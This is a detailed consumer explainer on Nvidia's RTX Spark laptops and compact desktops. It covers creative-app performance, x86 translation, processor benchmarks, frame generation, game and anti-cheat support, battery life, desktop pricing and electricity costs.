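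The ASUS ProArt PX13, with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395, kept up with them in Lightroom but fell far behind in Photoshop, Premiere and DaVinci Resolve, a video editor known for its color tools. A laptop with an Intel Panther Lake processor and an RTX 5070 also fell behind.

RTX Spark was not part of that test. In June, Notebookcheck estimated that its graphics processor would perform between the laptop versions of the RTX 5070 and RTX 5070 Ti, and between the M5 Pro and M5 Max in creative programs. The second estimate looks optimistic for Photoshop, since a much faster Nvidia graphics card had already performed worse than the M5 Pro. Adobe's updates may have narrowed the gap since then, and RTX Spark doesn't have to copy images between two pools of memory as those laptops did.

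Nvidia says its GeForce RTX laptops run AI effects in DaVinci Resolve up to twice as fast as MacBook Pros. Both this claim and Osthoff's results can be true, because AI effects are only part of an editor's work. An editor who uses them all day has a better reason to choose Nvidia than one who mostly cuts and exports.

In Jon Peddie Research's *First look at the Asus ProArt P16 powered by Nvidia’s RTX Spark* (2026), Hernan Quijano tried local AI and rendering in a beta of Blender on a $4,399.99 P16 with 64GB of memory. He judged the hardware strong, especially the graphics processor, but thought specialized programs for Windows on Arm still had to mature.

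Both ASUS laptops have good screens for this work. In Creative Bloq's test, the P14's screen covered 97% of P3, the range of colors used for digital cinema. The P16 works with an optional stylus, but the Surface Laptop Ultra does not. But Quijano found the P16's brightness control awkward. ASUS tells owners to avoid flicker by leaving the Windows brightness fixed and dimming the screen in its own app, but the keyboard's brightness keys change the Windows setting.

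### Can it handle 90GB scenes and 12K video?

Nvidia's 90GB scenes need a 128GB machine. If the graphics processor can use 96GB of that memory, as the German tests suggest, a 90GB scene leaves 6GB for everything else the renderer needs, which is tight but believable. On Quijano's 64GB laptop, the recommended setting in the ASUS app reserved only 31.8GB for graphics, though a slider can change the split.

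Such a scene may not run smoothly. In November Nvidia promised to render scenes of more than 90GB "in real time". The chip reads memory at 300GB/s, so reading 90GB takes 0.3 seconds. If it had to read the whole scene for every frame, it could render about three frames a second. But most views need only part of a scene, because a camera in one room doesn't see every texture in the building. Real-time rendering is therefore possible for some scenes, and an artist should test one of her own before paying $5,899.99 for the memory.

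The claim about video editing became more modest over time. In June Nvidia promised editing of 12K 4:2:2 video, as Creative Bloq's *Will Nvidia RTX Spark laptops end the Mac vs Windows debate* and Videomaker's *NVIDIA RTX Spark brings 12K editing to laptops* reported. The October announcement that Gibson covered promised 8K. On November 18 Nvidia promised smooth editing of 4:2:2 video without giving a resolution.

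The chip probably has enough memory bandwidth for 12K video. A 12K frame has about 80 million pixels and takes about 200MB once decoded, at 10 bits for each brightness or color value. At 24 frames a second, that is 4.8GB a second, a small part of the 300GB a second the chip can move. Memory capacity matters more, because an editing program that kept ten seconds of decoded 12K video ready for playback would need 48GB. PhotoWorkout's *Is NVIDIA’s RTX Spark the Windows PC* therefore reasonably credits the 128GB pool with making such projects practical on a laptop. The decoder must also support the exact format the camera records, which a buyer can check only with her own footage.

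According to the October announcement, both jobs also work "even when unplugged". This is plausible for video, because a dedicated decoder uses little power. But rendering a large scene keeps the graphics processor busy, so it would probably drain the battery about as fast as an agent running nonstop.

### What Ray Reconstruction does in Blender

Blender's Cycles renderer works out the color of each pixel by following rays of light through the scene in random directions. With only a few rays per pixel, neighboring pixels get different results by chance, so the image looks grainy. Halving the grain takes four times as many rays, and cutting it to an eighth takes 64 times as many.

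The problem is worst in the viewport, the window where the artist arranges the scene. Each time she moves a lamp, Cycles starts again from a grainy image, and she has to wait before she can judge the lighting.

Blender 5.3 adds Nvidia's DLSS 4.5 Ray Reconstruction to this window. A neural network uses the grainy image, earlier frames and information about the surfaces to estimate how the image would look with many more rays. According to Videomaker, the feature uses the second generation of Nvidia's transformer model, a type of network that language models also use. Walker says the preview is close to final quality while the artist works.

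The preview is still an estimate, so a fine pattern or a faint reflection may look different in the finished render. The feature also isn't a reason to choose RTX Spark over an ordinary Nvidia laptop, because Walker's requirements, Blender 5.3 and a current Nvidia driver, aren't specific to the new chip. RTX Spark's advantage is that it can fit a larger scene in memory.

### An agent that animates a picture

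Nvidia also showed Hermes Agent operating Photoshop and ComfyUI, where users build image and video jobs by connecting blocks, each of which does one step. Suppose an illustrator has a picture of a heron beside a lake and wants the bird to take off. Following Nvidia's outline, the work would go roughly like this:

1. She describes the result to Hermes in ordinary language.
2. Hermes uses Photoshop to separate the heron from the background.
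3. She and the agent define how the bird should move.
4. ComfyUI runs a video model on the laptop, which generates the clip.
5. RTX Video Frame Generation adds frames between the existing ones to reach 60 a second.
6. RTX Video HDR widens the range of brightness, so that she can adjust the colors in an editing program.

The fifth step can save a lot of time. Videomaker reported that the feature could multiply the number of frames by four. For a five-second clip at 60 frames a second, the slow video model would then need to make only 75 of the 300 frames. Fast or complicated movement, such as beating wings, is harder to fill in convincingly.

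She would still wait several minutes for each attempt, judging by the DGX Spark's video tests. On a 32GB laptop, the video model and the language model behind Hermes may also be too big to stay in memory together.

At Adobe MAX, visitors used a similar workflow to turn sketches into images and animations for a shared digital picture of Miami. The demonstration used prepared tools, so it doesn't show how often the agent would fail on an ordinary project. But mistakes do less harm in this kind of work, because the artist can see at once whether the result is wrong.

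Adobe also announced local connections on November 10 that give agents more direct access to Photoshop, Illustrator, Premiere and After Effects, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Adobe Powers a New Era of Creativity* (2026). The connections use MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard that lets an agent call a program's functions instead of finding buttons on the screen.

### What still needed a native version

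People who bought a laptop on the first day had to run Illustrator, InDesign and Substance 3D Painter through translation. Substance 3D Stager, which arranges and lights 3D models for product pictures, was the main program in Adobe's original plan still without a native version in late November. Adobe had promised native versions of Painter and Stager together, but Nvidia's November list included only Painter of the two, as a beta.

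PhotoWorkout lists DaVinci Resolve, CapCut, Topaz Photo, Cinema 4D, Redshift and Affinity among the non-Adobe programs whose makers had committed to the platform before launch. A commitment doesn't guarantee a finished native version, so buyers should check the download page for each program they depend on.

Plug-ins need to be checked separately, because a native program generally can't load one made only for Intel and AMD processors. An old effect may therefore be missing from the new Premiere. A video editor who needs it can use the translated version of the program, if it is still available, but that version runs more slowly.

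## How well do they run games and ordinary Windows programs?

RTX Spark laptops run ordinary Windows programs well, though Apple and Qualcomm processors are faster at tasks that use a single core. Hundreds of games were ready at launch, but Call of Duty won't arrive until 2027. Nvidia promised more than 100 frames a second at 1440p. That figure is believable mainly if it includes frames the game itself didn't draw. Reviewers disagree about battery life, and any claim that it lasts all day can only apply to light work.

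### How Windows runs programs made for Intel and AMD

Intel and AMD processors use a set of instructions called x86, while the N1X uses a different set called Arm. For example, an x86 processor can add a number from memory to a running total with one instruction, but an Arm processor needs one instruction to fetch the number and another to add it.

Windows 11 runs x86 programs on Arm processors using a translator called Prism. Prism translates a short block of the program's instructions into equivalent Arm instructions and runs them. It saves the translated block to reuse when the program reaches that point again. A translated program is still slower than a native one because it often needs more instructions for the same work. Prism also has to preserve the order in which the program writes to memory, which x86 processors guarantee more strictly than Arm ones do.

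Much of a program's work is not slowed by translation. Windows itself runs natively, so opening a file or drawing a menu takes no longer in a translated program than in a native one. The graphics processor has its own instructions, which Nvidia's driver prepares in the same way for native and translated games.

The closest figure for how much translation slows the processor comes from the DGX Spark, on which Tom's Hardware reported that Box64, a translator for Linux, reaches about 80% of native speed. Prism is different software, so its figure may differ, but 80% is good enough for an example. If the processor needs 10 milliseconds to prepare each frame of a game at native speed, it needs 12.5 milliseconds at 80% of that speed, and the highest possible frame rate falls from 100 to 80 a second. But if the graphics processor takes 20 milliseconds to draw each frame, the game runs at 50 frames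 a second either way. Translation therefore slows games most when they already run very fast or give the processor a lot to do, as large strategy games do.

Translation also slows loading. Barr's *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra Review* (2026) found that some demanding programs, especially games, took longer to load than on x86 computers, "and not just the first time you run them". Keeping the translated blocks evidently doesn't remove the whole delay.

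Prism can't translate drivers, which run inside the Windows kernel. A device or program that depends on its own driver needs an Arm version of that driver. An old scanner, an unusual audio interface or a company's VPN may fail on an RTX Spark laptop even though its software opens normally.

This hardly matters for most office work, because Microsoft Office and the main web browsers have had native Arm versions for years. Barr credits Qualcomm's earlier Arm laptops with much of the growth in native programs. Anyone with an Arm laptop can check which programs are native in Task Manager, where an optional "Architecture" column on the Details page shows whether each running program is Arm64 or x64.

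### How fast is the processor?

Tom's Guide tested the 20-core chip in a Surface Laptop Ultra with Geekbench 7, which runs a range of common computing jobs and converts the times into scores. Higher is better:

| Chip | Single-core | Multi-core |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX Spark (20 cores) | 2,604 | 23,610 |
| Apple M5 Pro | 3,690 | 29,659 |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme | 3,214 | 23,645 |

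Single-core speed affects how quickly a web page appears or a menu responds, because programs often do these things one step at a time. Apple's M5 Pro scores 42% higher than RTX Spark in the single-core test, and Tom's Guide called RTX Spark's processor "a crack in the armor". If the benchmark is a fair guide, a one-core job that takes the M5 Pro 10 seconds would take RTX Spark about 14.

Qualcomm's lead of 23% is more awkward for Nvidia, because the Snapdragon is also an Arm chip for Windows laptops. Clock speed may explain much of the lead. Qualcomm advertises up to 5GHz for its fastest cores, 22% more than the N1X's 4.1GHz.

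With all cores working, RTX Spark ties with the Snapdragon and trails the M5 Pro by a fifth. This score matters for jobs the computer can divide among its cores, such as compressing a large folder or compiling a program. RTX Spark's 20 cores together do only nine times as much work as one, partly because ten are power-saving cores and partly because they all share the chip's power.

An engineering sample showed a similar pattern in July. According to Notebookcheck, it scored 540 points with one core and 5,771 with all cores in Cinebench 2026, a rendering test. A screenshot also listed power limits of 80 watts for long jobs and 95 watts for short bursts, though retail laptops may have different settings.

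Other reviewers came to the same conclusion about the processor. Chiappetta praised its multi-core speed, and Hellard (2026), in *The Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra has all the on-device AI you devs*, liked its multithreaded performance but thought low single-core speed and mediocre battery life held the laptop back. Hellard also asked what the machine offers ordinary office workers, and doubted that they would strain it much. That seems right. The laptop is fast enough for email, but someone who mostly writes email would pay at least $2,599.99 for a processor that isn't especially quick at it.

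Programs that still need translation run even slower. If Prism also reduces speed by a fifth, an x86 program would run as though the chip had a single-core score of about 2,100.

The cheaper laptops have 18 cores. They should feel much the same in everyday use but run perhaps a tenth slower on jobs that use every core.

### Why 100 frames a second can mean different things

A game draws a new picture, or frame, many times a second. DLSS is a group of Nvidia AI features that increase the number of frames shown, and two of them change what a frame rate means.

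**Upscaling** draws each frame at a lower resolution, then enlarges it with a neural network that also uses earlier frames. A 1440p picture is 2,560 by 1,440 pixels. In DLSS's "Quality" mode, the game draws about 1,707 by 960 pixels, or 44% of the total, and in "Performance" mode it draws a quarter. The result can look very close to a picture drawn at full resolution, although fine details such as wires and distant leaves may shimmer.

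**Frame generation** adds frames between those the game draws. According to Rastogi, the newest version can multiply the frame rate by up to six, or change the multiplier during play to reach a target frame rate the player sets.

Generated frames make movement look smoother, but they don't make the game respond faster, because the game takes account of the mouse or controller only in frames it draws itself. There are several ways to put 100 frames a second on the screen:

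| Frame generation | Frames the game draws each second | Time between drawn frames |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 100 | 10 milliseconds |
| 2x | 50 | 20 milliseconds |
| 4x | 25 | 40 milliseconds |
| 6x | About 17 | 60 milliseconds |

The delay a player feels is longer than you would expect from the last column. The PC has to finish the second of two drawn frames, then hold it back while it shows the generated frames that go between them. Nvidia's Reflex feature recovers some of this time by stopping the processor from preparing frames too far ahead. Nvidia lists Reflex 2 for RTX Spark, including Frame Warp, which shifts a finished frame slightly to match the latest mouse movement.

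Most people would be happy playing a story game at 50 drawn frames a second. At 17, the picture may look smooth while the controls feel sluggish, and a competitive shooter would be miserable to play.

### Does it reach 100 frames a second at 1440p?

In June NVIDIA promised that the laptops would run big-budget ("AAA") games at more than 100 frames a second at 1440p, with ray tracing on and with help from DLSS and Reflex. (Ray tracing follows rays of light through the scene.) The promise leaves out how many of those frames DLSS would generate, so the laptop could be anything from very fast to fairly slow with a lot of generated frames.

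The early demonstrations did little to show how well the laptops run games. *Alan Wake 2* ran smoothly at 1440p with path tracing, the most demanding kind of ray tracing, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Locks In Major AAA Game Support* notes that it relied on DLSS 4.5, multi-frame generation or both. Tom's Guide's *I just tested Nvidia RTX Spark laptops for video editing* reports that Nvidia refused to show frame rates. It put both *Alan Wake 2* and *Pragmata* above 100 frames a second, but that was a judgement by eye, and nobody can count rendered frames that way.

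The DGX Spark gives a better idea of how well the chip renders games. Notebookcheck reported in 2025 that a Reddit user got about 50 frames a second in *Cyberpunk 2077* at 1080p with medium settings. Nvidia then published advice on gaming with the machine, mainly to turn on DLSS with multi-frame generation. This supposedly raised the game to over 175 frames a second at 1080p, with high settings and heavy ray tracing. Multi-frame generation could at most quadruple the frame rate at the time, so the chip may have been rendering only about 44 frames a second. Notebookcheck called the higher rate artificial.

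The Reddit result allows a rough test of Nvidia's promise. A 1440p picture has 78% more pixels than a 1080p one, so without upscaling the game might manage only 28 frames a second at medium settings. But with upscaling in Quality mode, it would draw a fifth fewer pixels than at 1080p, so it could stay near 50 frames a second. Adding 2x frame generation would bring that to about 100.

This assumes that the graphics processor limited the frame rate and that the Reddit user wasn't already using upscaling. The DGX Spark also gets more power than the laptops, and it ran the game through a Linux translator instead of Prism. Still, the estimate suggests that the laptops could reach Nvidia's number in a demanding game if about half of the frames are generated. Ray tracing would lower the number of drawn frames and require a larger multiplier. Older or simpler games may well reach 100 frames per second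 without upscaling or frame generation.

Reviewers who tested the Surface in October differed on how much this matters. Tom's Hardware concluded that gaming isn't the platform's strong suit, while TechRadar's *I've been testing Nvidia's RTX Spark chip* called it a great all-round package for people who want to play games, edit and program on the move. Both views can be reasonable, since the chip is impressive for a slim laptop that also does other things, but a gaming laptop with an RTX 5070 Ti costs about as much as the cheapest model.

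A laptop with an RTX 5070 Ti should be faster in most games than one with the N1X. Notebookcheck noted in June that the N1X has slightly more graphics cores than the laptop RTX 5070 Ti but gets much less power, so it has to run them more slowly. The N1X's memory is also slower.

Barr found that Apple's M5 Max has higher raw graphics speed than RTX Spark, but far more games come out for Windows than for the Mac. Notebookcheck expected Nvidia's better drivers to help RTX Spark outperform the M5 Max in games that run on both systems.

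Results with frame generation off are more useful for comparing reviews. If a chart shows only the frame rate with it on, dividing that number by the frame generation multiplier gives a fair idea of how the game will feel.

### Which games run, and which are blocked?

*Spielen auf RTX Spark* (Schilling, 2026) reported a week before launch that hundreds of games would work from the start. Most don't need a native version. The bigger obstacle is anti-cheat software, which online games use to catch players who cheat, for example by altering the game's memory to see through walls.

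Many anti-cheat programs install a driver in the Windows kernel, because a cheat could hide from an ordinary program. Prism can't translate that driver. Even if Prism translates the game perfectly, the player can't join a match unless the anti-cheat software starts. The game's developer can solve this with an Arm version of the driver, without changing the rest of the game.

Nvidia spent the summer persuading publishers to support RTX Spark. In August, it announced that it was working with Electronic Arts (EA) on a native version of EA's anti-cheat software, Javelin. Game\*Spark's *『Apex Legends』『ARC Raiders』がNVIDIA新SoC「RTX Spark」対応へ* (2026) described anti-cheat software as the obstacle to games on Arm. Windows Central reported that makers of anti-cheat software had worked on support for the new chip.

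| Game | Status on RTX Spark |
|---|---|
| *Alan Wake 2* | Native Arm version, on show in June |
| *Pragmata*, *Fortnite* | Playable through translation in June demonstrations |
| *Battlefield 6*, *EA Sports FC 26* | Native anti-cheat planned for launch day |
| *EA Sports F1 25* | Native anti-cheat announced in August |
| *Apex Legends*, *ARC Raiders*, *The Finals* | Support announced in August |
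| *Phantom Blade Zero* | Out since October 28, with ray tracing and DLSS 4.5 |
| *Portal with RTX*, *Half-Life 2 RTX* demo | Support added on October 28 |
| *Minecraft Java Edition* with path tracing | Available through RTX Remix since late October |
| *Call of Duty* | Planned for 2027 |

The *Fortnite* result comes from The Shortcut's *Surface Laptop Ultra hands-on review* (2026), which also reports that *Indiana Jones and the Great Circle* played well. The launch-day plan for EA's games comes from Andreadis's *RTX Spark laptops will launch with support for EA's Javelin Anticheat* (2026). Andreadis also reports that Ubisoft's games would work, in *ARC Raiders, THE FINALS, and Ubisoft game support confirmed for RTX Spark*.

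The day before launch, Chiappetta still listed "some anti-cheat incompatibility" among the chip's drawbacks, so games covered by an August announcement may not work in October.

*Call of Duty* is the most conspicuous missing game. Devine (2026) reported in *Call of Duty will be on RTX Spark at some point* that the series and its anti-cheat software would support Arm in 2027. Microsoft, which owns the series, was selling a $5,899.99 laptop that couldn't play one of its own biggest games. Once a series of that size supports Arm, other publishers will have less reason to ignore Arm.

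The October 28 additions didn't help much with anti-cheat, since *Phantom Blade Zero*, *Portal* and *Half-Life 2* are single-player games. Someone who mainly plays one online game should check with its publisher before buying, and try the game before the laptop's return period ends.

### How AI game characters work

Nvidia also wants games to use the chip for characters that players can talk to. Its technology for this, ACE, was among the gaming announcements it made alongside RTX Spark in August. Suppose a player tells a computer-controlled teammate, "Bring me a bandage." A character of this kind would work roughly as follows:

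1. A speech-recognition model turns the player's words into text.
2. The game adds what the character knows, such as what it is carrying and where the enemies are, and a list of things it can do.
3. A small language model picks an action from the list and writes a short reply.
4. The game carries out the action, using its ordinary rules for walking and handing over objects.
5. A voice model speaks the reply, and an animation model works out how the character's lips and face should move to match the sound.

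The third step is much like an agent choosing a tool, except that the tools are game moves. It also limits what can go wrong, because the character can only take actions on the list, however strange its reply.

The language model has to be small because the game needs the same chip. Even with Nvidia's small Bolt E4B, the chip needs roughly 10 milliseconds to read the parameters for each token, more than half the time available for one frame at 60 frames a second. If the model generated a character's reply as fast as possible, the game could stutter. But people speak only three or four tokens a second, so the game could generate the reply at that pace and use about 4% of the memory bandwidth. On a 24GB laptop, the bigger problem is fitting the model, the game and Windows into memory together.

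These characters don't require RTX Spark. In 2025, the Korean publisher Krafton added an early version to its life simulation *inZOI*. A model with about 500 million parameters planned what the characters did, and it ran on ordinary Nvidia graphics cards. Nvidia said in June that Krafton was working to bring its games to the new chip.

AI characters were a poor reason to buy one of these laptops on October 16. The chip supplies only the computing power, and each developer has to build the characters into its own game. The main RTX Spark updates that Rastogi listed on October 28 included better lighting in several games but no new AI characters.

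### Does the battery last all day?

Nvidia promised "all-day battery life" for the laptops. Microsoft made the same claim for the Surface Laptop Ultra in June, but Notebookcheck found that the announcement gave few details. "All day" could mean eight hours of typing or fifteen hours of video with the screen dimmed.

The reviews are mixed, even for the same laptop:

| Reviewer | Laptop | Verdict on the battery |
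|---|---|---|
| Barr | Surface Laptop Ultra | Lasts a work day |
| Hellard | Surface Laptop Ultra | Mediocre |
| TechRadar | Surface Laptop Ultra | Disappointing |
| Creative Bloq | ASUS ProArt P14 | Lasts all day |

TechRadar's *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra review* adds that the battery life is "drastically shorter" than a MacBook Pro's. The review and Barr could both be right, because a laptop can last eight hours in an office and still run out long before a MacBook. Chiappetta, who was judging the chip rather than a particular laptop, called battery life decent.

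The reviewers may also have done different things with their laptops, and with this chip that makes an enormous difference. Dividing a battery's capacity by the power a laptop uses gives the running time. The table does this for the two ASUS laptops. The results are calculations, and the power figures are for the whole machine, including its screen:

| Average power | ProArt P14 (90Wh) | ProArt P16 (99.9Wh) |
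|---|---|---|
| 9 watts | 10 hours | 11 hours 6 minutes |
| 15 watts | 6 hours | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 45 watts | 2 hours | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80 watts | 1 hour 8 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes |

The P14 has to average about 11 watts to last eight hours, which is realistic for writing and browsing at moderate brightness. Even a few minutes of heavy work cuts into that time, since 15 minutes at 80 watts uses as much energy as nearly two hours at 11.

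Translated programs probably also shorten battery life a little, because the processor must run more instructions to get the same result. This gives people who often work away from a charger another reason to install native versions.

Games use far more power. In June Nvidia told PC Gamer (*Nvidia RTX Spark's gaming battery life*) that battery life in games would be "better than anything you've seen before on RTX laptops", but its product marketing lead, Mark Aevermann, avoided promising a specific figure. Two hours of play at 45 watts would be good for a laptop with Nvidia graphics, but the chip would have to run well below its 80-watt limit. Players can reduce power use by capping the frame rate so that the chip doesn't draw more frames than necessary.

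The companies' claim that the laptops stay fast without a charger is stronger. Barr lists strong unplugged performance among the Surface's advantages. Many gaming laptops slow down sharply on battery because their processor and graphics card together can use more than 200 watts, more than the battery can safely supply for long. An 80-watt chip draws much less power.

Games may still run slower on battery than on the charger, and each maker can choose different power settings for battery use. An owner can check for a difference by playing the same part of a game with and without the charger, in the same Windows power mode and with frame generation off. Dynamic frame generation could hide a slowdown by adding more generated frames on battery, which would keep the displayed frame rate almost the same.

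## What do the compact desktops of November 2026 add?

The compact desktops have the same chip as the larger RTX Spark laptops, but they can run it at up to 140 watts instead of 80. The extra power makes AI image generation about a fifth faster but barely changes the speed of ordinary programs. The bigger advantage is that a desktop can stay on all day, so an agent can keep working while the owner sleeps or travels with a laptop.

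### Which desktops are on sale?

ASUS, Dell and MSI started selling their models on November 18. Microsoft's Surface RTX Spark Dev Box came a little later. In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Surface RTX Spark Dev Box costs an eye-watering $6,000* that it would ship in November. It was in stock on November 28, when Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026) compared prices on the makers' US stores.

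| Desktop | Memory and storage | Size | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASUS ProArt GR1X | 64GB or 128GB; room for two drives | 150 × 150 × 51mm, 1.48kg | Under $6,000 |
| MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ | 64GB and 1TB, or 128GB and 4TB | 1.3 liters | €4,599 or €7,999 |
| Dell Creator Edition Desktop | 128GB and 2TB | Taller than Dell's GB10 desktop | $7,590 |
| Surface RTX Spark Dev Box | 128GB and 2TB | – | $5,999.99 |

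(The ASUS price comes from Voltgrid News, which counts both the GR1X and the EdgeMesa among machines under $6,000 in the US without saying how much memory that buys.)

The Dell costs $1,590 more than the Dev Box for the same chip, memory and storage. With a 1TB drive, the Dell costs about $400 less, which is still about $1,200 more than the Dev Box.

A 128GB Surface Laptop Ultra costs $5,899.99. The Dev Box costs $100 more, even though it has no screen, keyboard or battery, but it has twice the storage, and Microsoft charges laptop buyers $400 for an extra 512GB. The desktop is therefore somewhat cheaper for equivalent parts, though having to buy a monitor may cancel out the saving.

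Nvidia requires desktop makers to use the full 20-core chip but lets them fit from 24GB to 128GB of memory, according to Timm's *MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ mit Nvidia RTX Spark im Test*. The ASUS and MSI desktops both start at 64GB. Desktop buyers therefore avoid the weakest laptop configuration, 18 cores with 24GB, but they also have no equivalent of the $2,599.99 laptop.

MSI's larger model costs €3,400 more than its smaller one and adds 64GB of memory and 3TB of storage. Someone who needs only the extra storage can buy the smaller model and replace the drive. Timm found the drive easy to reach by removing four screws, though one has a seal over it. The slot takes only 42mm drives, and nobody makes one that short with more than 4TB.

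In June, Wccftech's *Hands On With NVIDIA’s First RTX Spark Laptops & PCs* called MSI's desktop the smallest the site had seen. The GR1X is slightly smaller according to the published dimensions, at about 1.15 liters.

The GR1X has four USB-C ports, HDMI, Wi-Fi 7 and 10-gigabit Ethernet, and can drive four 4K screens, according to TechPowerUp's *ASUS Announces Availability of the ProArt GR1X*. ASUS doesn't mention any of the older rectangular USB ports that many keyboards and wireless mouse receivers need. The computer draws power through one of the USB-C ports, as Notebookcheck's *ProArt GR1X* (2026) reported in August, so three are left for other devices. ServeTheHome saw four USB-C ports, HDMI and 10-gigabit Ethernet on Dell's desktop in June, and Wccftech counted two more USB-C ports and a microSD card reader on the other side.

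The fast Ethernet is useful because AI models are large files. Copying the 65GB gpt-oss-120b from a storage box on the same network takes at least 52 seconds at 10 gigabits a second, and nearly nine minutes at the 1 gigabit a second of most home networks.

Acer, Gigabyte and HP were still preparing their desktops at launch, and Walker gave no dates beyond "coming soon". Wccftech had handled HP's in June and found it rather heavy, with large vents at the front and back. ServeTheHome photographed a Lenovo model around the same time, but Nvidia's November list doesn't include Lenovo. Watson (2026) reports in *NVIDIA’s RTX Spark Desktops Are Finally Here* that Nvidia also announced a developer kit at SC26, the year's main supercomputing conference.

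### How much faster are they than the laptops?

Nvidia told Timm that the extra power makes the desktops up to 15% faster. In *I tested NVIDIA’s RTX Spark in an ASUS mini PC*, Hunt and Bowden (2026) measured a larger gain of nearly 22% in AI image generation on the GR1X. An image that takes the desktop a minute would take a laptop about 73 seconds.

That gain is about what one would expect from 75% more power. A chip needs a higher voltage to run faster, so its power use rises much more steeply than its speed. A common rule of thumb is that power grows with the cube of the clock speed, so running 20% faster takes about 1.73 times the power (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2).

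The gain disappears in short tests of the processor. Ackerman (2026), in *The Era of the AI Super-Desktop Has Arrived*, ran Geekbench 7 on a 128GB EdgeMesa, and his scores are almost the same as those Tom's Guide got from a Surface laptop:

| Geekbench 7 | Surface Laptop Ultra | MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Single-core | 2,604 | 2,620 |
| Multi-core | 23,610 | 23,193 |

A single core uses too little power for either limit to matter. In the multi-core test, the laptop can probably exceed 80 watts for long enough to keep up. The desktop should do better in jobs that last many minutes, such as rendering an animation.

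Text generation should also not be much faster on the desktops than on the best laptops, because their memory is no faster. The extra power helps more when the model processes a long document.

In *Cyberpunk 2077*, Ackerman's desktop reached 66 frames a second without frame generation, at roughly 1,900 by 1,200 pixels with medium ray tracing. DLSS was in "Balanced" mode, in which the game draws about a third of the pixels. With 4x frame generation, the frame rate rose to 220. The game itself drew a quarter of those frames, or 55 a second, which is fewer than before because generating the others also takes processing power.

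### What reviewers made of them

For Tom's Guide's *Nvidia RTX Spark mini PC benchmarks*, Jason England spent a week with a mini PC after a month of testing RTX Spark laptops. He considered local agents, creative work and games, called the machine brilliant, and summed it up as "power user heaven, wallet hell". He added that "unless you're Tony Stark, the AI tax is optional", meaning that most people can do without the hardware that makes these machines expensive.

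Nearly every reviewer objected to the price. Hunt and Bowden thought a "significantly higher price" offset the extra performance, and they had doubts about the GR1X because of a design flaw. Bithrey (2026), in *Asus's Nvidia RTX Spark mini PC impressed me with its local AI*, found the GR1X's graphics faster than any laptop version's and liked it for creative work and AI. He also complained about the price and an odd selection of ports.

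Kampman (2026), in *MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ review*, asked how much a buyer would give up for Windows. The question is especially fair for a desktop, because a desktop buyer can choose Linux by buying the DGX Spark or a related machine, while a laptop buyer who wants an Nvidia chip with 128GB of memory has to take Windows.

### Why an always-on agent suits a desktop

Most laptops sleep when the lid is closed, which stops any agent running on them. The owner can change that setting and leave the laptop plugged in, but then she can't take it anywhere without interrupting the work. Hours of heat also age the battery faster. A desktop avoids these problems and has more room for cooling. ASUS says the GR1X's two fans and four heat pipes allow it to host agents around the clock.

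Slow text generation matters less when nobody is waiting for the result. At 13 tokens a second, a long piece of reasoning is tedious to sit through, but it can run overnight as long as it finishes by morning.

An always-on machine can also do more work with the same chip by running several jobs at once. In StorageReview's tests with Qwen3.8 27B, the GR1X wrote 13.1 tokens a second for one request but 40.0 in total for eight, because each time the chip fetches a parameter, it can use it for all eight answers. At those speeds, an agent writing 40 reports of 3,000 tokens each overnight would need about two and a half hours to write them one at a time, but 50 minutes in groups of eight, provided that there is enough memory for eight contexts.

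A household or small office can share one desktop, through PAIR for example. By the same figures, if eight people send requests at the same moment, each gets five tokens a second, about as fast as most people read. With two or three people, the speed should feel comfortable.

A desktop has weaknesses as a host for an agent. It has no battery, so even a short power cut ends whatever the agent was doing. Windows sometimes restarts to install updates, and the owner should check that her agent starts again afterwards. An agent that goes wrong overnight can do damage for several hours before anyone looks, so a sandbox is more important than on a laptop that someone is using.

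### What a day of it costs in electricity

Suppose the streamer from the earlier example buys a compact desktop and leaves it on. Her day might look like this:

| Time | What the desktop does | Time spent working |
|---|---|---|
| 2 a.m. | Transcribes and sorts the previous evening's clips | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 7 a.m. | Reads new email and writes a plan for the day | 15 minutes |
| 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. | Answers requests from her laptop in another room | 1 hour 15 minutes in total |
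| 9 p.m. | Makes pictures for the next stream | 1 hour |

The best available power measurements come from machines with the closely related GB10 chip. Tom's Hardware measured a DGX Spark at about 35 watts when idle with no screen attached, 40 watts with a 4K screen, and 160 watts at the wall when the graphics processor was busy. Geerling found that Dell's GB10 desktop idled at around 30 watts, which he thought high for an Arm computer (*Dell's version of the DGX Spark fixes pain points*).

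Her desktop uses 0.64 kilowatt-hours in four hours of work at 160 watts, and slightly more, 0.70, in the 20 hours it sits idle at 35 watts. The total is 1.34 kilowatt-hours a day. At 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to the US average for households, that costs 24 cents a day, or about $88 a year.

| Use | Electricity a day | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Idle all day | 0.84 kWh | $55 |
| Four hours of work | 1.34 kWh | $88 |
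| Working all day | 3.84 kWh | $252 |

These are probably slight overestimates for RTX Spark, because the GB10 machines have an extra network card that draws power, and running language models usually takes less than 160 watts. Either way, electricity costs little compared with the desktop itself.

### RTX Spark desktop or DGX Spark?

The two kinds of machine have nearly the same chip and the same maximum memory, and they run models at similar speeds. They differ mainly in operating system and in how well they connect to each other:

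| | RTX Spark desktop | DGX Spark and other GB10 desktops |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Windows 11 | DGX OS, Nvidia's version of Ubuntu Linux |
| Network | 10-gigabit Ethernet | The same, plus a ConnectX-7 card |
| Dell's price with 128GB and 2TB | $7,590 | $7,901 |

Linux is the better choice for much AI development, including work with server programs such as vLLM and SGLang. RTX Spark owners can run many Linux tools through Microsoft's Windows Subsystem for Linux, but they have to set it up and maintain it. A DGX Spark, however, is a poor fit for someone who also wants Photoshop or a large choice of games. Ackerman, who has long reviewed consumer technology and also writes for the computer retailer Micro Center, says many AI developers prefer Linux but he is more comfortable with Windows.

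The ConnectX-7 card links machines at 200 gigabits a second, 20 times as fast as the Ethernet port. Two linked 128GB machines can hold a model of 400 billion parameters at four bits per parameter, which takes 200GB and would not fit on one machine.

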